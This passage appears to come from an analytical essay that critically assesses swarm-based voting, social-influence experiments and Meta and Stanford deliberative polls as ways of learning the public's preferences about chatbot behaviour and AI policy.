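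Swarms probably did better because they registered how strongly people preferred each option. In the apple and orange example, members of the first camp would each lose 15 cents if the group chose orange instead of apple, while members of the second would each lose 10 cents if it chose apple. Everyone would earn nothing if the group failed to agree. The second camp had less to lose by giving way, and the puck let both camps hold out. None of the three voting rules collects information about strength of preference, but a ballot would if people honestly stated what each option was worth to them in cents. The experiment therefore shows that a swarm can beat voting rules that ignore strength of preference, but not that it can beat a survey that measures it.

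The voting figures also don't account for how real voters might have behaved, such as voting for their second choice if they expected a tie. Later accounts can easily give the impression that the researchers tested this. For example, Magoulas (2023) says in *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, that participants voted individually before joining the swarm.

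The same benefit would be harder to get on moral questions. In the fruit tasks, holding out was a reasonable sign of having more money at stake. On a question about moral commentary, the people who hold out longest may care most, or they may just be stubborn or good at the game.

### Labour and Conservative voters: satisfaction with the result

Willcox and colleagues studied real political disagreements. They first tested six ranking questions on 42 British voters and kept the three that most divided Labour and Conservative supporters. These three questions, each with six items to rank, covered the government's objectives, the issues it should prioritise, and immigration policy.

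Of the 237 participants in the main study, 67 worked in four groups of 8 to 20. They ranked the items alone in a survey, then together as a swarm, by repeated elimination. The researchers also used the survey to produce a majority list and a Borda list. The 67 then privately ranked the three unlabelled lists by how satisfied they were with each. The other 170 participants had no part in making the lists, but also compared them.

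Among those who had taken part, the swarm list was ahead of the majority list on all three questions, but significantly so on only one. It never differed significantly from the Borda list. Outsiders gave the following average positions, where 1 is the most satisfactory list and 3 the least:

| Group that made the lists | Swarm | Borda | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (8 people) | 1.77 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
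| Group 2 (20 people) | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Group 3 (20 people) | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| Group 4 (19 people) | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| Average of the four | 1.93 | 1.90 | 2.05 |

Outsiders significantly preferred the Borda lists from groups 2 and 3 and the swarm lists from group 4. Overall, Borda was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.233). The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that outsiders were slightly more satisfied with the swarm, which its own figures contradict. Nesta, the British innovation foundation that funded the study, summarises the result more accurately, saying that people were happier with the swarm's results than with the majority vote's, but found swarm and Borda results similarly satisfactory.

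The majority list was a weak baseline. The researchers ranked items only by how many people had put each one first, and broke ties at random. With eight people and six items, several items may get no first places, and their order is then random.

The study also does not isolate the effect of live feedback, because the swarm used repeated elimination and the surveys did not. The researchers could have applied a similar rule to the survey rankings, removing the item that most people had put last and then counting again. If people had been as satisfied with that list as with the swarm's, the puck would have added nothing they could notice.

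An earlier Unanimous AI test, reported in *Swarms vs Polls*, is closer to the question of values, though much cruder. 43 Americans chose the top five priorities for the next president and Congress from a list of 24, first by survey and then as a swarm. Both methods put universal healthcare first and job creation second. The survey's other three priorities were eliminating poverty, defeating ISIS and reducing wealth inequality, while the swarm's were repairing infrastructure, ensuring fair elections and reducing the cost of college.

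Two-thirds of the participants said the swarm's list represented their own priorities better, and 74% said it better represented the group's, though they had just made that list together and so had a reason to like it. Unanimous AI suggests that surveys encourage people to give abstract, altruistic answers, while having to negotiate makes their answers more realistic. That may be so, since some participants said eliminating poverty was not a realistic goal. But people asked for their priorities may reasonably name the problem that matters most, even if nobody knows how to solve it. In a swarm, they may look for something others will accept. A developer might want either answer, but should not treat one as more sincere than the other.

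### Who ran the tests, and what they left out

Most of the favourable evidence comes from employees of the company that sells the product. This doesn't make the results false. Willcox and colleagues reported that a simple Borda count did as well as their own system, and they released data that others can use to check their work. But the company's researchers chose the questions, the rival methods and the measure of success, and these choices often favoured the swarm, as with the calculated votes in the fruit experiment and the majority lists in the voter study.

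Readers can also easily mistake a joint study for an independent one. In their white paper, Rosenberg and Willcox say that Stanford University published a 2018 study in which swarms of radiologists made 33% fewer errors. Magoulas describes what appears to be the same study under Rosenberg's name. A later paper, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019), lists Unanimous AI alongside Stanford. In it, 13 radiologists in two groups assessed 50 chest X-rays. The swarms were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the average individual and 80% for either a majority vote or an average of the radiologists' estimates. The swarms therefore made a third fewer errors than individuals, but only a fifth fewer than methods that combine judgments without live interaction.

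The following table compares the designs of the three main experiments and two tests by outsiders:

| Study | Private re-survey after the swarm | Control for order | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willcox and colleagues, school subjects | No | No, survey always first | Two from the company; the third gives a Berkeley affiliation and a company email address |
| Rosenberg and Willcox, fruit payouts | No, but payouts fixed what people wanted | Not applicable, since nobody voted | Both from the company |
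| Willcox and colleagues, British voters | No, only a private comparison of the lists | No, survey always first | Two from the company, two from universities |
| *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform*, knee scans | No | Individual answers always first, but 15 days earlier | All from a university |
| Magoulas, general knowledge | No | No, individual answers always first | A student, with access and training from the company |

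The order matters because people have had more time to think about a question by the second time they answer it, and that alone could explain some of the difference between survey and swarm. Researchers could check this by having half the groups do the swarm first, or by giving some people a second survey instead of a swarm. None of the three main experiments did either.

### Tests by outsiders

The San Francisco study is the closest thing to an independent test of the puck. Three experienced radiologists and five trainees looked for damage in 36 knee scans, first alone and then, after at least 15 days, in swarms. The researchers scored how well the answers agreed with what surgeons had found, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the experienced radiologists, the score rose from 0.11 with a majority vote to 0.34 with the swarm. For the trainees, it rose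 from 0.07 to 0.37. The experienced radiologists correctly recognised 2 of the 15 undamaged knees by majority vote and 8 as a swarm.

These are large improvements, but the researchers say that the study was too small to show a statistically significant difference from individual or majority votes. The 15-day gap made people less likely to remember their earlier answers, but it also gave their judgments time to vary by chance, and nobody read the scans alone a second time to measure that variation. Knee scans also have correct answers, so the study provides little evidence about values.

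Magoulas tested a newer version of the platform, in which people move a slider instead of pulling a puck. Forty-eight friends and acquaintances estimated ten percentages, such as the share of the world's population that is left-handed. They had 25 seconds to answer alone, then 25 more to adjust their answers while watching everyone else's. The group's average moved closer to the truth on five questions, moved further away on four, and stayed the same on one. Only three of the changes were statistically significant, and all three were improvements.

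Individual answers improved more consistently than the group's average. The average person's error fell on nine of the ten questions, mainly because people with extreme answers moved towards the rest. On the tenth, about what share of people had caught Covid-19, the correct answer was 44%, but the group's average rose from 61% to 64%. That rise could be chance, but it shows that people can follow each other without becoming more accurate.

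Some people in the slider study may have changed their estimates without changing their minds, because the instructions told them to move at least two percentage points in either direction or their answer would not count. When asked what share of the planet is covered by water, which many people already knew, 18 of the 48 changed their estimate by exactly two points. Magoulas suspects that the rule forced many of them to move.

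Other researchers have studied wordless agreement without the company's software. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, Vorobeychik, Joveski and Yu (2017) had groups of 20 people try to agree on red or green within 60 seconds. Each person could see only the choices of their neighbours in a network. In half the set-ups, ten people earned more if the group chose red and ten earned more if it chose green. Groups agreed in 60% of games without messages and in more than 83% of games where messages could reach everyone.

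More surprisingly, groups agreed more often when their communication was restricted. They agreed in 77% of games when they could only report how many of their neighbours had chosen each colour, and in 67% when they could write whatever they liked. Knowing where the group stood seems to have helped people agree more than free conversation did. A puck gives everyone that kind of information all the time, so quick agreement in a swarm doesn't by itself show that people have found the answer they like best.

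Agreement can also favour a few well-placed people. *Networked Games* summarises 81 similar experiments, of which 55 ended in agreement within a minute. In 27 of the 81, a minority preferred one colour and was well placed in the network. Groups agreed in 24 of those 27, always on the minority's colour. This result doesn't carry over directly to a puck-based swarm, where everyone sees the same screen, but it shows that a group can agree on an option most of its members didn't prefer.

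The newest of these experiments is also the most like a swarm. Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, had groups of 7 to 10 people search a virtual world for the largest of four sites. Participants controlled small vehicles and could communicate only by moving them. They earned a reward only if everyone gathered on the correct site within 100 seconds. In 554 trials, the groups agreed 469 times and were right 412 times.

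When people could see all the sites from a distance, they were more likely to change direction as more of the others backed an alternative, especially when the sites were hard to tell apart. They were less likely to switch once they were close to a site. In some trials the researchers secretly showed two members the right answer. Those groups succeeded 98% of the time, even though the others did not know that anyone had been told. The informed members moved more independently, often moving away from the group and heading straight for a site.

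That kind of persistence was useful because the two people were right. In a swarm about moral commentary, the others could not tell whether someone was holding out because of knowledge, strong feeling or obstinacy. Coucke and colleagues warn that the results might have been very different for subjective preferences, where they expect the wish to conform to be the main influence.

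## Why people move towards answers they can see

In the school-subjects experiment, people moved towards the group's median answer without hearing any arguments. Psychologists have two explanations for this, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. Informational influence means treating other people's answers as evidence of the right answer. Normative influence means going along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval, whatever one privately thinks.

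*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes how Deutsch and Gerard told the two apart. Solomon Asch had found in 1951 that people would give an obviously false answer to a factual question when everyone else in the study disagreed with them. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with one group who could see each other and another who answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group did so significantly less.

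On a question of fact, following others can be reasonable. Suppose ten people estimate what share of users ignore moral advice they didn't ask for. If nine say about 80% and the tenth says 30%, the tenth should probably move towards 80%, because nine people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Following others is harder to justify on a question of values. If nine people want the chatbot to keep quiet about polygyny, the tenth learns what they want, but the organiser asked for the tenth's own preference. If the tenth switches to match them, the final count shows ten people in favour of silence and leaves out what the tenth originally wanted.

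The tenth person may still have good reasons to reconsider. The others may have noticed a drawback that the tenth missed, or the tenth may want a rule that most people can live with. If there are moral truths, other people's judgments may also be evidence about them. But a total alone doesn't show what the others noticed, and an organiser who wants to know what people could live with can ask them directly.

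A private re-survey helps less against informational influence than against normative influence, because people who took the total as evidence have really changed their minds. Becker adds that outward compliance can become real belief over time, since people like their opinions to match their behaviour.

### Averaging: the DeGroot model

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly average the answers they see. In a simple version, each person does this in every round:

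new answer = own weight × own answer + (1 − own weight) × average of the others' answers

Suppose three people, A, B and C, rate how much moral commentary a chatbot should offer, from 0 (none) to 10 (a great deal). They start at 0, 3 and 9. In the first case below, everyone has an own weight of 0.5. In the second, C listens less and has an own weight of 0.8.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting answers | 0 | 3 | 9 |
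| Equal weights, round 1 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Equal weights, round 2 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Equal weights, eventually | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| C listens less, round 1 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| C listens less, round 2 | 4.31 | 4.50 | 6.68 |
| C listens less, eventually | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

With equal weights, the group ends at the average of its starting answers, so a survey would have produced the same number and the live session has only hidden the disagreement. In the second case, the group ends well above that average. When everyone sees everyone else, each person's influence on the final answer is proportional to 1/(1 − w), where w is the weight they give their own answer. The values for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 5, so C has five-ninths of the influence.

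Whether this is a problem depends on why C listens less. C may know more than the others if the question is factual, but a question of values may have no such knowledge behind it, in which case C gets more than half the say only because C is hard to persuade.

### Copying: the information cascade

Groups can also go wrong when people answer one after another. Economists made this argument in two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

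Take a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether most users ignore unrequested moral advice. Both answers start out equally likely, and each participant has a piece of private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Participants can see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their own evidence. Say they answer "yes".
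2. The second person's evidence also points to "yes", so they agree. (If it had pointed to "no", the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out. Assume that people follow their own evidence in that case.)
3. The third person's evidence points to "no". But the first two answers reveal two pieces of evidence for "yes", so the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3, a probability of 70%. The third person sensibly answers "yes".
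4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "yes" either way, and so learns nothing from that answer. They are in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

A hundred people may now have answered "yes", but the total reflects the evidence of only two. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two people are both wrong and a 49% chance that they are both right. Otherwise they disagree and the process effectively starts again. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). A majority vote among 101 people answering alone would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

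People in this model reason correctly and have no wish to fit in, but the model applies only if they are unsure. Someone who knows exactly what they want from a chatbot has no reason to defer to two strangers. Respondents who make up an opinion on the spot, though, may well take a visible total as a hint.

### Estimates: when seeing others' answers helps

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of seeing other people's estimates without discussing them. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for being close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw either the group's average, everyone's individual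 estimates or nothing.

Students who saw others' answers converged strongly and became more confident than students who didn't, but their collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. Without seeing others' answers, students barely changed their own as a group, so answering repeatedly can't alone explain the convergence.

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can damage a crowd's judgment. This is a little too pessimistic, as a simple identity shows:

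squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

Suppose the truth is 5 and two people guess 2 and 10. Their average guess, 6, has a squared error of 1, which equals their average individual squared error (17) minus the variance of their guesses (16). If they move to 5 and 7, the average guess is still 6, and the calculation becomes 2 − 1. The group's average is no more accurate, but both people are much closer to the truth. Becker cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that found this kind of individual improvement.

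The lost variety matters more to a developer asking about values than to someone estimating murders. If some members of a group start at 2 and others at 10, they disagree about moral commentary, and the developer needs to know that. After the session, the same people would look close to agreement and might be more confident in their answers.

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran an experiment, first published in 2017, in which it clearly helped people to see others' answers. They recruited 1,360 people for estimation tasks such as judging the calories in a plate of food. Some worked in networks of 40, where each person answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In 13 of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in another 13 one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

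In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, the average person's error by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. People in a control condition, who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, improved by only 3% individually, and their group averages did not improve significantly. The researchers attribute the equal networks' improvement to the people who started out more accurate, who revised their answers less and so pulled the others towards the truth, much as C pulled A and B. In the networks with a central person, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

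Equal connections do not guarantee an improvement, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those from Zurich and from Becker's team. Equal influence worked better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their average, but unequal influence worked better when a few people had made enormous guesses, because these distort an equal average. For example, the Zurich students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, though half were 130 or lower and the true figure was 184.

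### Songs, comments and a televised debate

All these gains were in accuracy. Musical taste is a better comparison because, like values, it has no answer key. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero.

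In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed songs by number of downloads instead of arranging them randomly. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

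A visitor to any of these worlds would have seen a clear ranking and could easily have taken it for the public's taste. Some of the effect probably comes from attention, since people can only download what they have noticed. The same would apply to chatbot principles if participants saw a long list with the most popular at the top.

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that a comment's first rating can influence how later users rate it. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site, and they randomly gave some of them an artificial first rating. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, a comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get a positive vote from the next person who saw it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. An artificial negative rating had no such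 lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

At least some of the rise in scores came from changes of opinion, rather than from the fake vote attracting people who vote positively anyway. Taylor's summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), reports little evidence that different kinds of people voted. The same groups of users gave a larger share of positive votes. Positive herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, general news or "fun". Lorenz and colleagues had guessed that herding would be stronger where no correct answer exists. The result for politics fits that guess, although the categories come from only one website.

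The experiment most like a swarm took place during the last televised debate of the 2010 British election. Broadcasters sometimes show a moving line, called the worm, that tracks the live reactions of at most a few dozen undecided voters. In *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) showed the debate live to 150 students with a worm that one of the researchers secretly controlled. The worm favoured Gordon Brown, the prime minister, for half the students and Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, for the other half.

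| | Said Brown won | Said Clegg won | Said Cameron won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm favoured Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Worm favoured Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

"Who won?" is partly a question about how other people reacted, so viewers had some reason to consult the line. But the line also shifted whom they wanted as prime minister, even among those who had named a favourite beforehand. They gave these answers on paper after the debate, when the line was no longer on screen. Viewers who said they disagreed with the line still moved in its direction.

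However, each group watched in its own lecture theatre, so a few people laughing or groaning could have influenced everyone in the room, and the researchers can't separate that from the effect of the line. They also had to tell the students about the deception straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted until election day.

Davis and colleagues mention an earlier test with clips from a German talent show, in which a negative worm lowered viewers' ratings but a positive one didn't raise them. The reverse happened on the news site, so live feedback may not always push people towards approval.

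### Whether a bad start corrects itself

An early lead does not always last. In an experiment reported in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), each trial had enough participants to settle down, and the better option eventually became the more popular one every time. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) uses data on preferences, matters of taste and facts to give a condition for when this happens. A slight majority can sway people even when nothing draws attention to it. The group can get stuck with the worse of two options if this pull is stronger than the difference in quality between them, but corrects itself if the pull is weaker.

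For values, "quality" has to mean something like how many people would choose an option if they answered alone. Suppose 55% would choose silence on polygyny and 45% moral commentary, but commentary takes an early lead by chance. If being ahead wins an option an extra 3 people in every 100, then 48% of newcomers choose commentary and its lead shrinks. If it wins an extra 10, then 55% choose commentary, and it stays ahead even though most people would have chosen silence if they had answered alone. An early lead is therefore most likely to change the result on close questions, which are also the ones where a developer is most likely to want the public's help.

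### How to make a live session less prone to herding

As a precaution, organisers can collect first answers privately, which gives them a record of what people thought beforehand to compare with the final result. The Delphi method, which organisations use to combine expert opinions, does this with questionnaires. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), participants answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and then answer again, and the organiser takes an average at the end. People can still move after answering privately, as Lorenz's students and Becker's participants did.

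Participants should also know that nobody else will see these first answers. In Zurich, even first estimates seem to have varied less when students knew the group would see them, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have felt uneasy about standing out.

Running totals are riskier than some other kinds of feedback. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions. Before answering, participants saw either the crowd's leading answers so far, the three latest answers, three answers from very confident people, or nothing. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd was right 72% of the time when people saw nothing and 67% when they saw the leading answers. The other two kinds of feedback made no significant difference. When the first three people did badly, crowds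 that saw the leading answers did not recover, while the others did.

An organiser could therefore hide the total until a good number of people have answered independently. Honeybees and ants do something similar when they choose a nest. Baltzersen's *Human Swarm Problem Solving* (2022) describes a model with 40 individuals who are each right two-thirds of the time. If copying starts after 5 to 15 of them have made the same choice, the group is wrong about 10% of the time, which is much better than one individual alone but worse than a majority vote. A puck-based swarm has almost no such delay, because the puck responds to the first pulls. Polis organisers can at least switch off the live picture of opinion groups.

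Extra time helps only under some conditions. In the self-correcting experiment, more choices gave the better option time to catch up. In the DeGroot model, more rounds bring the same people's views closer together, and anyone who is slow to change their view has longer to influence the others. A long session is therefore more likely to correct a bad start if new people keep arriving with views they formed elsewhere. In a swarm, the same people watch the same puck for up to a minute, and a longer time limit would not bring in new people.

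The best check on a result is to run several groups that can't see each other's answers, as Salganik and colleagues did. If the groups reach different answers, chance differences in the early responses may have decided the results. Agreement is reassuring only if there are enough groups. If each group were equally likely to settle on either of two answers by chance, three groups would still all agree a quarter of the time, but eight would all agree less than 1% of the time. A developer with 800 participants would learn more about herding from eight separate groups of 100 than from one group of 800, without taking more of the participants' time.

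## Discussion followed by a private ballot: deliberative polling

Deliberative polls already take several of these precautions. Participants answer privately before they meet, talk in many small groups that can't hear one another, and then answer privately again. In the discussions they hear other people's reasons, which a puck or a running total can't convey. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin et al., 2025) describes the aim as showing what the whole public would think about an issue under good conditions.

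### From the first survey to the last

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on the chatbot poll that Meta and the Stanford lab held in October 2023. It ran as follows:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.
2. About a third of them (5,476) were interested in taking part in a discussion. The organisers assigned 3,974 of these people to deliberate and 1,502 to a control group.
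3. The deliberators received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals.
4. Over a weekend, 1,545 people joined video discussions in groups of about ten. Software acted as moderator, managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people and stepping in if anyone was uncivil.
5. Each group chose questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in plenary sessions.
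6. Participants answered the survey again. So did 1,108 members of the control group, who had taken no part in the event.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied three polls held on the same software, which puts people into groups at random, limits each turn to 45 seconds and lets the group vote on when to move to the next proposal.

Only the stage before the final survey is interactive, so the result is still a private poll. The groups decide together when to move on and what to ask the experts, but they don't have to agree on any proposal. Someone who kept quiet to avoid an argument can still disagree with the group in the survey. The private survey protects against normative influence much better than a swarm does, though it protects less against informational influence.

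The participants were a random sample only in a loose sense. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and just 9.4% of those surveyed went on to deliberate. The organisers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as how much people enjoy discussing politics.

The deliberating and control groups could also differ, even if invitations had been random, because about 39% of the people invited to deliberate turned up, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. In the first survey, the two groups' answers differed significantly on at most three proposals in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but on 13 of 36 in Germany.

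### Chatbots: what moved and what stayed put

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour before and after, then the change in the average rating. The last column is the participants' change minus the controls' change.

| Proposal | Country | In favour before | In favour after | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
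|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15* |
| The same | US | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | 74.6% | 87.8% | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99* |
| Draw information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | 42% | 51% | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01* |
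| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | US | 42.7% | 58.3% | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| An assistant may respond in ways some people find offensive | US | 42.3% | 38.3% | −0.14 | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | US | 67.6% | 72.8% | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.25 |
| Let people use chatbots in their relationships only if the other person knows | US | 51.1% | 52.1% | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

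\* Statistically significant at the 5% level

Some of the changes in these rows may not be due to deliberation, because the controls moved in the same direction. American support for keeping entertaining chatbots in their role rose by almost 16 points, one of the largest increases in the poll. But the controls' average rating also rose, by about half as much as the participants', and the difference between the groups was not significant. Participants also became slightly less willing to let assistants cause offence, but the controls, who hadn't heard the arguments, shifted much further the same way.

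The largest German result, on national organisations, is also one of the least convincing. More than half of it comes from a fall in the control group's scores. The two groups started 0.7 points apart and finished about 0.3 apart, which could happen if chance had exaggerated the initial difference.

The finding about past conversations is stronger. Participants in all four countries turned against using them without telling the user, and did so more than the controls, although the difference from the controls was not significant in Germany. Across the 36 proposals and four countries, Chang and colleagues report 30 significant differences out of 144, when chance would produce about seven. Eleven were in Spain and only four in the United States, where chance would produce about two. The weekend therefore changed average opinion on some questions but left it much the same on most.

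The Stanford lab argues that the opinions that didn't shift also matter, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair reason for a developer to be more confident in those principles. But the average can stay the same even when individual participants change their views.

Support can rise because deliberation helps people with no opinion form one, not only because opponents change their minds. In Germany, the share who wanted informational chatbots to be consistent and predictable rose from 63.2% to 75.0%. Opposition hardly changed, falling from 10.4% to 9.7%, while "don't know" answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Over the whole chatbot poll, Goyal and colleagues found that "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls.

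### Agents, glasses and a state law

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash helped organise the poll. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefing materials.

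Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of inferring it from their language or location. Both summaries describe these conclusions without giving before-and-after percentages, so they show what participants thought at the end but not whether deliberation had changed their views.

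A poll on AI glasses in the same month gives a better view of how far opinions moved. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports these results for 319 Americans, with no subtraction for changes among controls:

| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.53 | 7.83 |
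| There should be no rules on using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 4.24 | 3.20 |
| The glasses should decide for themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 3.12 | 2.35 |
| The glasses should choose what to record but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 5.57 | 5.61 |
| Governments should decide how people use them in private | 14.9% | 15.2% | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The third row shows why support alone can be misleading. Support for letting the glasses decide barely fell, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7% as people who had been undecided or in the middle moved to opposing it. Participants worried about recording bystanders, though some made an exception for disabled users who would otherwise have to keep giving permission.

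The third AI poll, in October 2025, concerned proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make or inform decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. These samples are small enough that, on a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points for 202 people chosen at random and 14 points for 52.

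Discussion makes the margins wider still, because people in the same group hear the same arguments and may move together. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that a sample is worth:

effective sample = number of people / (1 + (group size − 1) × similarity within groups)

Similarity is 0 if people in the same group answer no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all give the same answer. With groups of ten and a similarity of 0.1, the 52 people from Colorado provide about as much information as 27 independent answers, and the margin of error is 19 points. A developer planning a deliberative poll should therefore consider the number of groups as well as the number of people.

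### How much people would have changed anyway

Goyal and colleagues offer the best estimate of how much more a deliberative poll changes people's answers than repeating the survey would. They examined whether the order of people's ratings changes, which averages can't reveal. Suppose Ana rates a proposal 3 and Ben rates it 6. If they later rate it 5 and 8, both ratings have risen but Ben's is still higher. If they rate it 7 and 5, their order has reversed.

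The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of people:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs that changed places

A tau of 1 means that nobody overtook anyone else. (When two people gave the same rating in only one of the surveys, the researchers broke the tie at random.) The results for a 2022 poll about the metaverse, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and for the chatbot poll were as follows. The shares in the last two columns follow from the formula:

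| Poll | Typical tau, participants | Typical tau, controls | Pairs that changed places, participants | Pairs that changed places, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 71 questions | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| Chatbots, 44 questions | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

Deliberation increased the reshuffling on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. The effect was consistent but small. Close to a third of the pairs in the chatbot control group changed places without any briefing or discussion. Someone who saw only the participants' answers could easily overestimate how much reshuffling the weekend added by a factor of about ten.

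Goyal and colleagues see the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views rather than simply drifting towards the middle. But the comparison covers people from different groups, so conformity within groups could also explain it. If every group drifted towards its own average, someone in a sceptical group could fall below someone in an enthusiastic one whom they had started above, and tau would drop. Comparing pairs within the same group would help to separate these explanations.

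The controls also came to agree more, with the spread of their answers shrinking on all but two questions in the metaverse poll and all but one in the chatbot poll. Among participants, the spread grew on 28 questions in the metaverse poll and four in the chatbot poll. So a small rise in agreement after an event is not evidence that discussion brought people together, and discussion sometimes leaves them further apart. A 2023 review of eighty papers, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that deliberation increased polarisation in about as many studies as it reduced it.

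### Briefing, reflection or discussion

A deliberative poll combines reading, thinking, talking and listening to experts, so a simple comparison with controls can't show which of these changed people's answers. In the chatbot poll, the share of participants in Germany, Spain and the United States who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. But people can learn what a word means without changing their view of what a chatbot should do.

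Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer looked at the stages separately in 2003, in research on citizens' juries, which are small panels of the public that hear evidence and discuss an issue. Attitudes changed more while people were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. If the same is true of deliberative polls, a developer could get much of the effect by sending people a good briefing and giving them time to think. (Fishkin and colleagues point to experiments by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2022 that separated parts of the deliberative polling method itself.)

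In a newer experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies by text in 391 groups of three. The policies were police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone read a short neutral briefing before giving their first opinion, so the briefing can't explain any later change in opinion.

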